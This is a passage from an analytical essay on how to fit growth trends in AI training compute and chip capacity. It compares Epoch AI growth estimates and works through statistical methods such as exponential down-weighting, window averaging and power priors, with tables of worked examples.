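An analyst in September 2027 could report a slowdown, and another four months later could report a recovery, even though both were looking at the same construction plans. A record also changes only when a bigger site opens, so its growth rate is unusually sensitive to the window's end date.

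The growth rate also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the single-site record, measured by electrical power instead of computing capacity, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The difference between the two growth rates implies that computing capacity per watt rose about 1.4× a year, close to the 1.34× that Pilz and colleagues found for 2019–2025. The two studies agree more closely on efficiency, which depends mostly on chips, than on growth in size, which depends on budgets and building schedules.

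### Total installed capacity

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for installed capacity that look hard to reconcile. Its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives a doubling time of ten months, or 2.3× a year, for Nvidia chips alone, in a series that starts in 2019. Its *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that capacity across all the major chip designers has doubled every seven months since 2022, or 3.3× a year. A summary of that finding, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1× for the annual rate. Over five years, the two central rates compound to 64-fold and 391-fold growth.

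The second series has wider coverage and starts later, so it is unclear from the headline figures which difference raised the rate. The quarterly table behind Epoch AI's price-performance estimate can help separate the two. Multiplying spending on each chip by its performance per dollar gives the computing power sold, and a trend can then be fitted for Nvidia alone and for all designers over the same quarters.

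| Quarters fitted | Nvidia chips | All designers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 to end of 2025 | 3.7× a year | 3.6× a year |
| Start of 2024 to end of 2025 | 3.2× a year | 3.1× a year |

Adding the other designers hardly changes the rate, but starting one year later lowers it by about 0.5. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch groups two Nvidia models made for China with other companies' chips. Leaving them out of Nvidia's figures probably makes its growth from 2023 look slightly too fast, but this should matter less from 2024, after the United States had restricted their export.

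Coverage could still raise the rate in another way. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for the other designers. If the fitted total simply added each company when its data began, it would count existing production as growth. This effect is limited because Nvidia supplies over 60% of the total. Even if the other 40% were added all at once in the middle of the window, where it would distort the fit most, true growth would be about 2.7× a year instead of 3.3×, which is still faster than 2.3×.

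Most of the difference therefore comes from the dates. The later series omits 2019–2021 and includes the sixfold surge of 2023, a year that gets about a third of the weight in a fit from 2022 to 2025. Wider coverage did not cause the surge. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's own revenue from computing products grew 3.4×, from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $38.9 billion a year later, and then 2.6×, to $102.3 billion, the year after that.

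The two series also measure different things. The Nvidia figure is for the stock of installed chips, while Epoch AI fitted the all-designer rate to the computing power sold each quarter. The stock and sales grow equally fast when growth is steady, but the stock's growth rate responds more slowly to a surge in sales because the stock includes everything bought earlier. Suppose sales have long doubled every year, then grow 6× in one year and 2.5× in each year after that. Ignoring retired chips, the stock grows 4× in the surge year, then 2.9× and 2.6× in the next two, still faster than sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports this pattern for 2025, when the global stock tripled but newly installed capacity grew 2.7×.

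Neither rate is a good estimate of how fast a single developer's computing capacity grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or roughly 4× a year.

For a forecast of total capacity over the next year or two, a fit that starts in 2024 is the most defensible, because it leaves out the surge that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. That fit gives growth of 2.5× a year, as Epoch AI reported in October 2026. A separate estimate listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* the following month is similar, at 2.6× in one year. For a longer forecast, leaving out the surge is harder to justify, because another could happen. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had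 recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

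## What does exponential down-weighting do to old data?

Exponential down-weighting keeps every observation in the fit but halves its weight each time its age grows by a fixed number of years, the half-life. This avoids the sharp cutoff created by a start date. For example, a fit to installed capacity that starts in 2023 counts that year's surge in full, while one that starts in 2024 ignores it. The main training-compute fits by Sevilla and colleagues and by Epoch AI have the same kind of cutoff, since they count every model after the start date equally and leave out all earlier ones.

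The usual version is discounted least squares, which finds the a and b that minimise

Σ wᵢ × (yᵢ − a − b × tᵢ)², with wᵢ = 2^(−ageᵢ ÷ h),

where yᵢ is the logarithm of a model's training compute, tᵢ its release date and h the half-life. With a half-life of three years, a six-year-old model gets a quarter of the weight of a new one, and a thirty-year-old model about a thousandth. The slope is

b = Σ wᵢ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ Σ wᵢ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

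where t̄ and ȳ are weighted averages. A hard cut-off is the special case in which the weight is 1 after some date and 0 before it. A rolling window moves that date forward as time passes, so a model counts in full until the day it drops out. Blok (1997), in *Discounted Least Squares Curve Fitting*, turned to discounting after fitting only the last N points of a changing series, which had made the forecasts depend on an arbitrary N.

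Down-weighting old data reduces the effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², which is the number of equally weighted observations that would estimate an average with the same precision. If the data include r models a year and reach far into the past, the effective sample size is about 2.9 × h × r, where h is the half-life in years. Distant points improve a slope estimate more than they improve an average, so the slope's standard error matches that of an unweighted window 5.2 half-lives long.

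### Two growth rates with age weights

Take again the history in which compute grew 0.17 OOMs a year until 12 years ago and 0.63 a year since. With evenly spread data, growth at age a affects the discounted slope in proportion to a × 2^(−a ÷ h). Growth at this very moment therefore has no influence, just as in an unweighted fit, and growth 1.4 half-lives ago has the most. Adding up the influence of the last 12 years gives the new era's share of the slope:

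share = 1 − (1 + k)e^(−k), where k = 12 × ln 2 ÷ h.

The table also shows how much precision is lost, assuming two models a year and a scatter of one order of magnitude around the trend. The last column combines bias and noise into a root-mean-square error.

| Half-life | New era's share | Doubling time | Effective sample size | Standard error (OOMs a year) | Total error (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
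| 1 year | 99.8% | 5.7 months | 6 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 2 years | 92% | 6.1 months | 12 | 0.072 | 0.081 |
| 3 years | 76% | 6.9 months | 17 | 0.039 | 0.115 |
| 6 years | 40% | 10.2 months | 35 | 0.014 | 0.275 |
| 12 years | 15% | 15.0 months | 69 | 0.005 | 0.389 |
| Hard cut-off at the break | 100% | 5.7 months | 24 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

A half-life as long as the new era itself gives a doubling time of 15 months, nowhere near the true 5.7. Such a fit would also look very precise, since its standard error is tiny. A one-year half-life removes the bias, but an error of 0.2 OOMs a year compounds over five years to a factor of ten in either direction. The standard error is

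σ × √((ln 2 ÷ h)³ ÷ (4r)),

where σ is the scatter, so halving the half-life nearly triples it. In this example the best half-life is about 2.1 years. With eight models a year there is less noise to average out, and the best half-life falls to 1.8 years.

The fitted line also ends too low, by 0.46 × 12 × 2^(−12 ÷ h) OOMs, where h is the half-life in years. It ends 18% too low with a two-year half-life and too low by a factor of 24 with a six-year half-life.

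Even the best half-life does worse here than a hard cut-off at the break, but that cut-off requires knowing when the break happened. An analyst who doesn't know might choose a rolling window of 10.5 years, which has the same standard error as a two-year half-life. If the break were three years old, the window would give the new rate 20% of the weight and the half-life would give it 28%. If the break were 12 years old, the window would give it 100% and the half-life 92%. Exponential weights are therefore a hedge against not knowing the date. They give the new rate more weight than the window does soon after a break, but they still give the old rate some weight after the window has dropped it. In general, with exponential weights, the new rate gets half the weight 2.4 half-lives after a break and 90% after 5.6.

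### Drifting growth or sudden breaks?

According to *Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005), Robert G. Brown developed the simplest form of the method in 1944 to track submarines for the US Navy, and later used it to forecast demand for spare parts. His 1963 book extended it to trend lines and other curves. Brown described the weights with a discount factor, which multiplies each observation's weight every period. With a factor of 0.9, an observation's weight halves every 6.6 periods. A period could be a month or a year, so a recommended factor means little without the length of the period.

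Mike West and Jeff Harrison used discount factors differently, to set how much the level and growth rate of a series can change at each step in their dynamic linear models. As Durham University's *Discounting* explains, the analyst divides the variance of the current estimates by a factor δ, typically between 0.9 and 0.99, before each new observation. This multiplies the weight of all earlier information by δ, so if the noise level is constant, an observation n steps old has weight δⁿ, as in Brown's method. Repeating the division at each future step of a forecast would make the variance grow exponentially, so analysts usually calculate the variance added at the next step and add the same amount at each later step.

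A single discount factor down-weights old data equally quickly when estimating the level and the growth rate. Ameen and Harrison (1984), in *Discount weighted estimation*, called the single-factor method attractive but limited for this reason, and generalised it. For compute, separate factors would let a forecast adjust quickly to a jump in level while discounting old data more slowly when estimating growth.

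Ledolter and Box (1976), in *Conditions for the Optimality of Exponential Smoothing Forecast Procedures*, showed that Brown's method gives the best possible forecasts for a straight-line trend only if the level and the growth rate both receive small random shocks in every period, in a ratio fixed by the discount factor. They saw no reason why real series should behave this way more often than any other, and no support for Brown's advice to choose a factor between 0.7 and 0.9. On IBM's daily share price, Brown's method with quadratic curves and a factor of 0.9 had a mean squared error of 187 one day ahead, compared with 92 for a model identified from the data, which came close to predicting no change. This result counts against the choice of curve as well as the weights. Gardner reports that later theory found exponential smoothing methods to be optimal for a much broader class of processes,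 but an analyst still has to match the method to the series.

Exponential down-weighting assumes small shocks in every period, whereas dividing the data into eras assumes abrupt changes. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives the best weights for both cases. If an average drifts a little in every period, the best weights are approximately exponential, and their half-life gets shorter as the drift grows relative to the noise. The half-life is about seven periods when the drift's standard deviation is one-tenth of the noise's, and 1.4 periods when it is half. If the average instead changes once, at a known date, the best weights are equal within each era and lower for the earlier one.

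Exponential weights suit an analyst who thinks the growth rate drifts as budgets, chip supply and methods change. An analyst who thinks it changed sharply around 2010 would do better with two weights, one for each era. Gradual drift is a reasonable assumption for the years since 2010 because the evidence for exact break dates is weak, but the difference between those years and the decades before is too large to look like gradual drift.

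One way to choose the half-life is to try several on past data and keep the one that would have forecast best. *Dynamic linear models with adaptive discounting* (2023) does this continuously, adjusting the discount factor to minimise the error one step ahead. This is harder for a five-year compute forecast because the modern data contain only two or three separate five-year periods. A half-life chosen while growth was steady will also probably be too long when growth next changes.

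### When older data still help

Dropping all data from before a known break does not always give the best forecast, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. They split the expected squared error into unavoidable noise in the future observation, squared bias, and uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. Starting the window before the break always increases the bias but can reduce the uncertainty, and when the break is small or recent, this reduction can outweigh the added squared bias. This is why, in the earlier two-rate example, starting two years before the break reduced the error with two models a year but not with eight.

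Pesaran and colleagues' formula for a single break in an average shows how much the older data can contribute. If the average shifts by d standard deviations of the noise after n observations, each newer observation should get 1 + nd² times the weight of an older one. Together, the older observations then count as much as n ÷ (1 + nd²) newer ones, which is less than 1 ÷ d² however large n is. That limit is four newer observations for a shift of half a standard deviation, and a quarter of one observation for a shift of two standard deviations.

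Their comparison of methods uses 100 observations, ten of them after the break, and assumes the forecaster knows the break's date and size. The figures are mean squared forecast errors relative to an unweighted fit.

| Method | Break of 0.5 standard deviations | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.884 | 0.600 | 0.258 |
| Data after the break only | 0.907 | 0.604 | 0.259 |
| Average over many windows | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.704 |
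| Exponential weights, factor 0.95 | 0.958 | 0.883 | 0.799 |

Exponential weights with a half-life of 13.5 observations do poorly after a large break because they leave more than half of the total weight on data from before the break. The best weights barely improve on dropping the old data, except when the break is small.

A similar calculation shows how quickly the old era loses its value for estimating growth rates. It assumes that the analyst knows the old rate of 0.17 exactly and estimates the new one from the years since the break, again with two models a year and a scatter of one OOM. The best weighted average of the two rates gives the old one a weight of s² ÷ (s² + 0.46²), where s is the standard error of the new rate and 0.46 is the true change in the rate.

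| Years since the break | Error using new data only | Best weight on the old rate | Error with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.47 | 51% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 2% | 0.058 |

Three years after the break, the new data are so noisy that the old rate should get half the weight, even though it is wrong by a factor of almost four. After 12 years, the old rate is nearly useless. A forecaster therefore had good reason to keep some data from before 2010 when working in 2013, but not in 2022. A power prior, a Bayesian way to discount an earlier era as a block, makes the same compromise.

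Pesaran and Timmermann found that the case for keeping data from before a break is stronger if the noise increased at the break and weaker if it fell. When the older data are much noisier, or the coefficients changed by a very large amount, the forecaster should use only data from after the break.

These gains are hard to obtain because the best weights depend on the date and size of the break, which the forecaster has to estimate from the same data. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, a method that calculated how much older data to include usually did slightly worse than dropping all of it. With a small break at observation 25 of 100, the standard procedure dated it at observation 16 on average. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, kept all the data and gave each interval between breaks its own weight, which reduced forecast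 errors in their simulations.

Pesaran and colleagues also derived weights for a forecaster who doesn't know when the break happened. If every date is treated as equally likely, an observation at position t out of T gets a weight proportional to −ln(1 − t ÷ T). The weights rise slowly at first and steeply at the end, so with 100 observations the newest counts 6.6 times as much as the middle one. In tests on GDP forecasts for nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009, these weights gave the largest improvement over equal weighting, while forecasts based on estimated break dates did poorly.

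When a series has more than one break, the best weights can be lower for the newest data than for the oldest. In one of Pesaran and colleagues' examples, the first era's average is slightly below the current one and the second era's is far above it. The best weights count each observation from the first era 1.2 times as much as a current one, and each observation from the second only 0.4 times as much, because the errors from the two older eras partly cancel. Compute could have a similar history, with slow growth before 2010, very fast growth in the mid-2010s and something in between now. Exponential weights always decline with age, so no half-life can produce this pattern. But using such weights would require more confidence in the size of each break than the compute data support.

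### Averaging over several windows

Someone who cannot choose a start date can fit the trend from many start dates and average the forecasts. Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, proved that after a single break this average is less biased than a forecast from the longest window. This is because every window ends today, so recent observations appear in all of them and old ones in only a few. In their example with 100 observations and a break ten observations from the end, averaging reduces the squared error by 0.31 times the noise variance if the break is one standard deviation. If there was no break, averaging increases the squared error by only 0.008 times the noise variance.

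In the two-rate example, averaging the slopes of all windows from 5 to 30 years long gives a doubling time of 7.1 months, compared with 10.9 months for the 30-year window alone. The new era gets 74% of the weight, and the standard error is 0.037 OOMs a year. Both figures are close to those for a three-year half-life, so averaging also effectively down-weights old data. The analyst still has to choose the shortest and longest windows, but the result is less sensitive to either choice than a single fit is to its start date.

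Averaging is most useful when breaks are hard to find. In simulations by Pesaran and Pick, it beat forecasts based on estimated break dates when the break was at most 0.75 standard deviations, but did worse when the break was one standard deviation. In their forecasts of weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures, averaging lowered the typical error by about 3% compared with using only the data after the last estimated break, and the improvement was statistically significant for eight or nine of the series. Exponential weights with a factor of 0.99 did equally well. An unweighted fit to all the data did almost as well, which suggests that most of the gain came from ignoring falsely detected or badly dated breaks.

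### Crowded recent years and missing models

AI data differ from these examples because they include far more recent models than old ones, which by itself gives recent years more weight. If the number of models released each year doubles every D years, an unweighted fit gives on average the same slope as evenly spread data weighted with a half-life of D. The number of models in Epoch AI's database has doubled about every four years since 2010, so adding a four-year half-life would make the combined half-life two years. Unlike the growth in the number of models, this added discounting makes the estimated slope less precise.

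Weights are still needed even when new models far outnumber old ones. In the earlier example, with 19 old and 98 new models, an unweighted fit to the data since 1952 still gave a doubling time of 14.5 months. Even a long half-life corrects most of this error.

| Half-life | Doubling time, evenly spread data | Doubling time, 19 old and 98 new models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.9 months | 5.8 months |
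| 6 years | 10.2 months | 6.6 months |
| 12 years | 15.0 months | 9.3 months |

With data like these, a half-life of three to six years gives an estimate close to the recent rate without relying on a handful of new models. A two-year half-life, which suits evenly spread data, would make the estimate less precise and barely reduce its bias.

Age is also a poor guide to accuracy, since both the oldest compute estimates and some of the newest are rough. If errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's "speculative" estimates have about ten times the error variance of its "confident" ones. Weighting by age alone would let recent speculative estimates dominate the fit. Dividing each model's age weight by the variance of its distance from the trend would limit their influence, provided that variance includes both ordinary scatter and measurement error.

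Age weights also cannot correct a biased selection of models. Suppose secrecy keeps the largest models of the past two years out of a database, and the recorded average for those years is half an order of magnitude (OOM) too low as a result. In an unweighted 12-year fit, this lowers the slope by 0.035 OOMs a year. With a two-year half-life, it lowers the slope by 0.060 OOMs a year, because the fit gives more weight to the years with missing models.

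Down-weighting helps when the growth rate for one kind of model has changed, as it did for language models after they caught up with the frontier around 2020. It cannot reconcile the different growth rates of notable and frontier models, because both groups cover the same years. The analyst therefore has to decide which models the forecast is about, and apply the same inclusion rule throughout, before choosing a half-life.

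## What does a power prior do with an earlier era?

A power prior is a Bayesian method that gives a whole earlier era a single weight, so it suits an analyst who thinks growth changed abruptly around 2010. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible growth rates. The likelihood measures how probable the observed data would be under each growth rate. The analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one, which gives the updated distribution, called the posterior.

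Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed building the prior from an older dataset and weakening it with an exponent:

posterior ∝ L(recent data) × L(older data)^a0 × initial prior,

where L is the likelihood, a0 is a discount parameter between 0 and 1, and the initial prior describes what the analyst believed before seeing either dataset. When a0 is 1, the older data count in full. When it is 0, they have no effect. In between, they favour the same growth rates but less strongly. If the older data make one rate 100 times as probable as another, an a0 of 0.5 reduces that to 10 times.

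The method comes mainly from medicine, where new data are expensive and similar old studies often exist. Ibrahim and Chen give the example of a tumour that appears in 4 of 50 animals exposed to a chemical and in none of 50 unexposed ones. That difference alone is not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but it can become significant if many past experiments show that unexposed animals almost never get the tumour. A later review, *The power prior* (Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, 2015), also lists uses in genetics, psychology, engineering and economics. The compute trends from OpenAI, Sevilla and colleagues, Lohn, and Epoch AI's 2024 update do not use power priors.

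### A weight on every old model

For a trend line, a power prior amounts to weighted least squares. Suppose that models scatter normally around the line with a known variance σ². The logarithm of the older data's likelihood is then, apart from a constant, −1 ÷ (2σ²) times the sum of squared distances from the line. Raising the likelihood to the power a0 multiplies that logarithm by a0. With a flat initial prior, the most probable line is therefore the one that minimises

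Σ (recent models) (yᵢ − a − b × tᵢ)² + a0 × Σ (older models) (yᵢ − a − b × tᵢ)².

With a power prior, every older model gets a weight of a0 and every recent one a weight of 1. *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models* (Chen and Ibrahim, 2006) extends this to several older datasets, each with its own a0. If each past year counts as a separate dataset and its a0 halves for every half-life of age, the fitted line is the same as with discounted least squares.

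The uncertainty ranges differ, though. A power prior treats an old model with weight a0 as if its scatter had variance σ² ÷ a0, whereas the standard error given earlier for discounted least squares assumes the same scatter at every age. With exponential weights and evenly spread data, the power prior's standard deviation for the slope is exactly twice that standard error. The wider range partly allows for the possibility that the old data follow a different trend.

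### Combining the two growth rates

The doubling times that Sevilla and colleagues found for 1952–2009 and 2012–2022, 21.3 and 5.7 months, correspond to 0.170 and 0.634 OOMs a year. Their 95% intervals imply standard errors of about 0.027 and 0.051. Suppose that the two eras share a growth rate, but each keeps its own level of compute. With a power prior on the old era,

combined slope = (new slope ÷ s_new² + a0 × old slope ÷ s_old²) ÷ (1 ÷ s_new² + a0 ÷ s_old²),

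where s_new and s_old are the standard errors.

| a0 | Weight on the old rate | Combined slope (OOMs a year) | Standard error | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.634 | 0.051 | 5.7 months | 1,470× |
| 0.01 | 3% | 0.619 | 0.050 | 5.8 months | 1,240× |
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.516 | 0.044 | 7.0 months | 380× |
| 0.5 | 63% | 0.342 | 0.031 | 10.6 months | 51× |
| 1 | 77% | 0.275 | 0.024 | 13.1 months | 24× |

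If the old era's data are counted in full, that era gets more than three-quarters of the weight, even though it has only 19 models and the recent era has 91. Its models cover 58 years instead of ten, and the information about a slope grows with the number of models times the square of the period they cover. By that measure, the old era has about seven times as much information as the recent one, or 3.4 times as much according to the published intervals. The old era's small standard error shows that the growth rate before 2010 is well measured, but that rate may still be a poor guide to growth after 2012.

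The fully pooled estimate also looks far too precise. Its 95% interval of 11.2 to 15.8 months overlaps neither the recent era's interval (4.9 to 6.7 months) nor the old era's (16.2 to 31.3 months). With a fixed a0, the width of the combined interval depends only on a0 and the two standard errors, so it would be just as narrow if the two eras' estimates had been identical.

The two slopes differ by about eight standard errors. Sevilla and colleagues chose the boundary after looking at the data, which exaggerates the difference somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain it. The case for a shared growth rate is therefore weak. Using a large a0 means assuming that growth hardly changed between these eras, although analysts separated them because it seemed to have changed.

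Forcing both eras onto a single line gives the old models even more influence, because the line has to pass near models from decades ago. In the earlier example, where the 19 old models and the 98 new ones follow two exact growth rates, an a0 of 0.01 raises the doubling time from 5.7 to 6.5 months, and an a0 of 0.1 raises it to 10.3 months. An analyst who wants to borrow only the old growth rate should therefore let each era have its own level.

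### Choosing a0 by judgement

Ibrahim and Chen recommend repeating the analysis with small and large weights on the older data, as in the table above, rather than relying on a single choice.

Their example of two trials of the AIDS drug zidovudine shows why. The older trial had 823 patients and the newer one 183. In the newer trial alone, the drug's estimated effect on the log-odds of death or disease progression was −0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the data could not show whether it helped. With the older trial counted in full, the estimate was −0.38, and the 95% interval excluded zero. Chen and Ibrahim later suggested an a0 of 0.415 for these trials, which gave −0.34 and an interval that just included zero. A reader who saw only one of these results would not know how much the conclusion depended on a0.

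It is hard to say what an a0 of 0.1 means in practice. Chen and Ibrahim offer a more intuitive scale by comparing the power prior with a hierarchical model, in which each era draws its growth rate from a common distribution. The two methods give the same answer when

a0 = s_old² ÷ (s_old² + d²),

where d is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the growth rates of two eras. An analyst can then choose d and calculate a0.

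| Typical difference between eras, d (OOMs a year) | Matching a0 | Combined doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13.1 months |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 8.4 months |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 6.6 months |
| 0.20 | 0.018 | 6.0 months |
| 0.46 | 0.0035 | 5.7 months |

An a0 of 0.1 is a lighter discount than it sounds, because it matches a typical difference of only 0.08 OOMs a year, while the measured difference is 0.46.

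Estimating d from other technologies can mislead. For example, when growth in the energy efficiency of computers slowed after 2000, the rate fell by only 0.07 OOMs a year. Using that as d would give an a0 of 0.13 and a combined doubling time of 7.3 months. But budgets can change faster than chips, so a d based on hardware history understates how much compute growth can vary.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best a0 for forecasting when the size of the difference between the eras is known. He scores forecasts by log-loss, which penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to what then happens. For a single growth rate, his formula reduces to the one above, with d as the actual difference. That gives an a0 of 0.0035, which practically drops the old data.

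Like Pesaran and colleagues' weights for averages, the formula caps what old data can contribute. Here the era before 2010 contributes no more than a single estimate of the current rate with a standard error of 0.46 OOMs a year. The more old data there is, the smaller a0 should be. In one of Reznik's calculations, 1,000 old observations have a success rate of 30%, the current rate is 50%, and the best a0 is about 0.005. Counting the old data in full raises the total penalty from 3.2 to 67.

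The exact value of a0 matters less, since using twice the best value hurts the forecast about as much as giving the eventual outcome 14% less probability. Reznik also finds that discounting all the old data works better than keeping a random part of them at full weight. That result does not apply to keeping only the years closest to the break, which might resemble the present more than earlier years do.

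Reznik shows that the best value of a0 stays at least approximately the same as the new era lengthens, provided the current rate is constant. New data reduce the old era's influence even with a0 fixed, which is why the best weight on the old rate fell from 51% to 2% in the earlier example.

### Letting the data choose a0

Ibrahim and Chen also proposed treating a0 as unknown, with its own prior. Their original formula is flawed because its result depends on which logarithm is used for compute. For the 19 models from before 2010, switching from base-10 to natural logarithms changes nothing about the models but divides their likelihood by about 8 million at every growth rate. This factor has no effect if a0 is fixed, but if a0 is unknown, the formula also raises the factor to the power a0, which makes an a0 of 1 about 8 million times less plausible relative to an a0 of 0.

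In 2006 Yuyan Duan, Keying Ye and Eric Smith, who were using historical data to assess water quality, published a version that avoids this. Their normalised power prior is

[L(older data)^a0 × initial prior ÷ C(a0)] × prior for a0,

where C(a0) is the total area under L(older data)^a0 × initial prior. The arbitrary factor appears in both the numerator and C(a0), so it cancels. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) explains that the original version violates the likelihood principle, which says that multiplying a likelihood by a constant should not change the conclusions.

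Omitting the constant can make a large difference. For the two AIDS trials, Ibrahim and Chen used the original formula with a prior for a0 centred on 0.5 and got a posterior average for a0 of 0.02, far below the 0.415 from Chen and Ibrahim's later method. Much of the gap probably arises because the likelihood of 823 yes-or-no outcomes is a tiny number, and a larger exponent makes it smaller still.

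In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) show that, for two estimated growth rates, the normalised version gives a posterior for a0 proportional to its prior times a normal density with variance s_new² + (s_old² ÷ a0), evaluated at the difference between the estimates. For the two compute eras and a flat prior on a0, the most probable value is 0.0035, the average is 0.012, and about 1% of the probability lies above 0.05. Averaging over this uncertainty in a0 gives a doubling time of 5.9 months.

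The data can determine a0 here only because the eras conflict so strongly. Pawel and colleagues prove that agreement is much less informative about a0. In their example, two trials compared two drugs for a bowel infection, and patients on one drug were 1.16 and 1.17 times as likely to recover as patients on the other. Yet the distribution of a0 hardly moved from its flat prior. Even if the results were identical and the new trial were infinitely large, the average a0 would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6.

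Pawel and colleagues explain that evidence about a0 comes from the number of datasets, so more observations within each one cannot make up for having only two. Chen and Ibrahim similarly note that several older datasets make it easier to estimate how much studies differ. Compute has only one clearly separate earlier era, and dividing it by decade would leave about three models in each piece.

Another problem is that if two datasets differ at all, the estimated a0 shrinks to zero as they grow, according to a proof cited in *ANPP* (2024), a paper on combining several old clinical trials. Reznik argues that this is less worrying than it sounds, because the best a0 also shrinks while the amount of information borrowed levels off. But he considers it a real loss that the method cannot reach an a0 of 1 when the datasets agree. Pawel and colleagues suggest empirical Bayes as one remedy. It picks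 the single a0 that makes the new data most probable, and it allows full pooling. For the compute eras, it gives an a0 of 0.0035.

### Priors that let go of old data

Brian Hobbs and colleagues (2011) developed the commensurate prior, one of two related methods that reduce the influence of old data when they conflict with new data. Statistical software such as *Bayesian Analysis of Generalized Linear Models with Historical Data* (2026) now offers it alongside the power prior. It assumes that the new growth rate is normally distributed around the old one with standard deviation τ. For a fixed τ, this is the same as a power prior with d equal to τ. But the analyst usually gives τ a prior, and a large gap between the eras then shifts the posterior towards large values of τ, which reduces the old data's influence. This works only if the prior on τ allows for large changes. If τ could not exceed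 0.1, the old data would still pull the doubling time up to at least 6.6 months.

A robust mixture prior assigns probability w to the old era's estimate applying to the new era. The remaining probability, 1 − w, goes to a wide distribution that allows almost any value for the new rate. New data raise the probability of whichever possibility predicted them better.

Suppose the wide distribution is centred on the old rate with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOMs a year. Even if an analyst begins 90% sure that the old rate still applies, the measured slope for 2012–2022 lowers that probability to less than one in a trillion. The exact figure depends on the extreme tail of a normal distribution and means little, but a much less extreme probability would give the same doubling time of 5.7 months.

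The methods differ more when the break is recent. In the next table, the growth rate is 0.170 in the old era and 0.634 in the new one. Two models appear each year, with a scatter of one OOM, and the new data happen to give exactly the right slope every time. The mixture starts with a w of 50%.

| Years since the break | Doubling time, power prior with a0 = 0.1 | Doubling time, power prior with a0 = 0.0035 | Doubling time, mixture prior | Probability that the old rate still applies (mixture) |
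|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.5 months | 9.1 months | 12.6 months | 53% |
| 6 | 13.4 months | 6.2 months | 6.6 months | 10% |
| 12 | 7.4 months | 5.8 months | 5.8 months | almost 0% |

The power prior with an a0 of 0.0035 does best, but choosing that value requires knowing in advance how much growth will change. The mixture comes close by the sixth year without that knowledge. After three years, however, it does not show whether growth has changed, because the data are so noisy that the old rate predicts them slightly better than the wide distribution does. At that point the posterior has a narrow peak near the old rate and a broad hump at faster growth, so the average of 12.6 months combines two quite different forecasts. With a0 fixed in advance at 0.1, the estimate adapts very slowly and is still 13.4 months after six years.

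### Using the years before 2022

A power prior is more useful for compute when the recent period is short and the older one resembles it. For example, Epoch AI estimates that compute for notable models grew 4.4× a year in the 27 months from February 2022, but this estimate is imprecise. Sevilla and colleagues, whose data run from 2010 to February 2022, give a doubling time of 5.6 months, which is also 4.4× a year. The two datasets use similar but not identical rules for including models.

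| a0 for 2010–2022 | Yearly growth since February 2022 (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5× to 11.8× |
| 0.05 | 2.6× to 7.4× |
| 0.1 | 3.0× to 6.6× |
| 1 | 3.9× to 5.0× |

A weight (a0) of only 0.05 removes about half the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. The recent data barely help in choosing the weight. With the normalised power prior, the average a0 moves only from 0.50 to 0.51, because a measurement this imprecise would be consistent with almost any earlier growth rate. The analyst therefore has to decide how much the growth rate could plausibly have changed. The 2018 slowdown in Epoch AI's preferred fit for frontier models, for instance, was a change of about 0.15 OOMs a year. If changes of that size are typical, the matching a0 is about 0.05, and 2.6× to 7.4× is the reasonable interval to report.

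## How have projections from different eras compared with later training runs?

Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a natural test of how well each of these trends worked as a forecast, because its training run is still the largest known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table below gives the average doubling time from several earlier models to Grok 4. Dates and compute come from Epoch AI's model table, apart from OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

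| From | Training compute (FLOP) | Months to Grok 4 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-LM (a Google language model), June 2007 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 217 | 360 million× | 7.6 months |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 153 | 1.1 billion× | 5.1 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017, OpenAI's estimate | 1.4 × 10²³ | 93 | 3,600× | 7.9 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, Epoch AI's estimate | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 93 | 770,000× | 4.7 months |
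| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 61 | 1,600× | 5.8 months |

AlexNet, the usual starting point, used a third as much compute as SB-LM had five years earlier, so it was not the largest model of its time.

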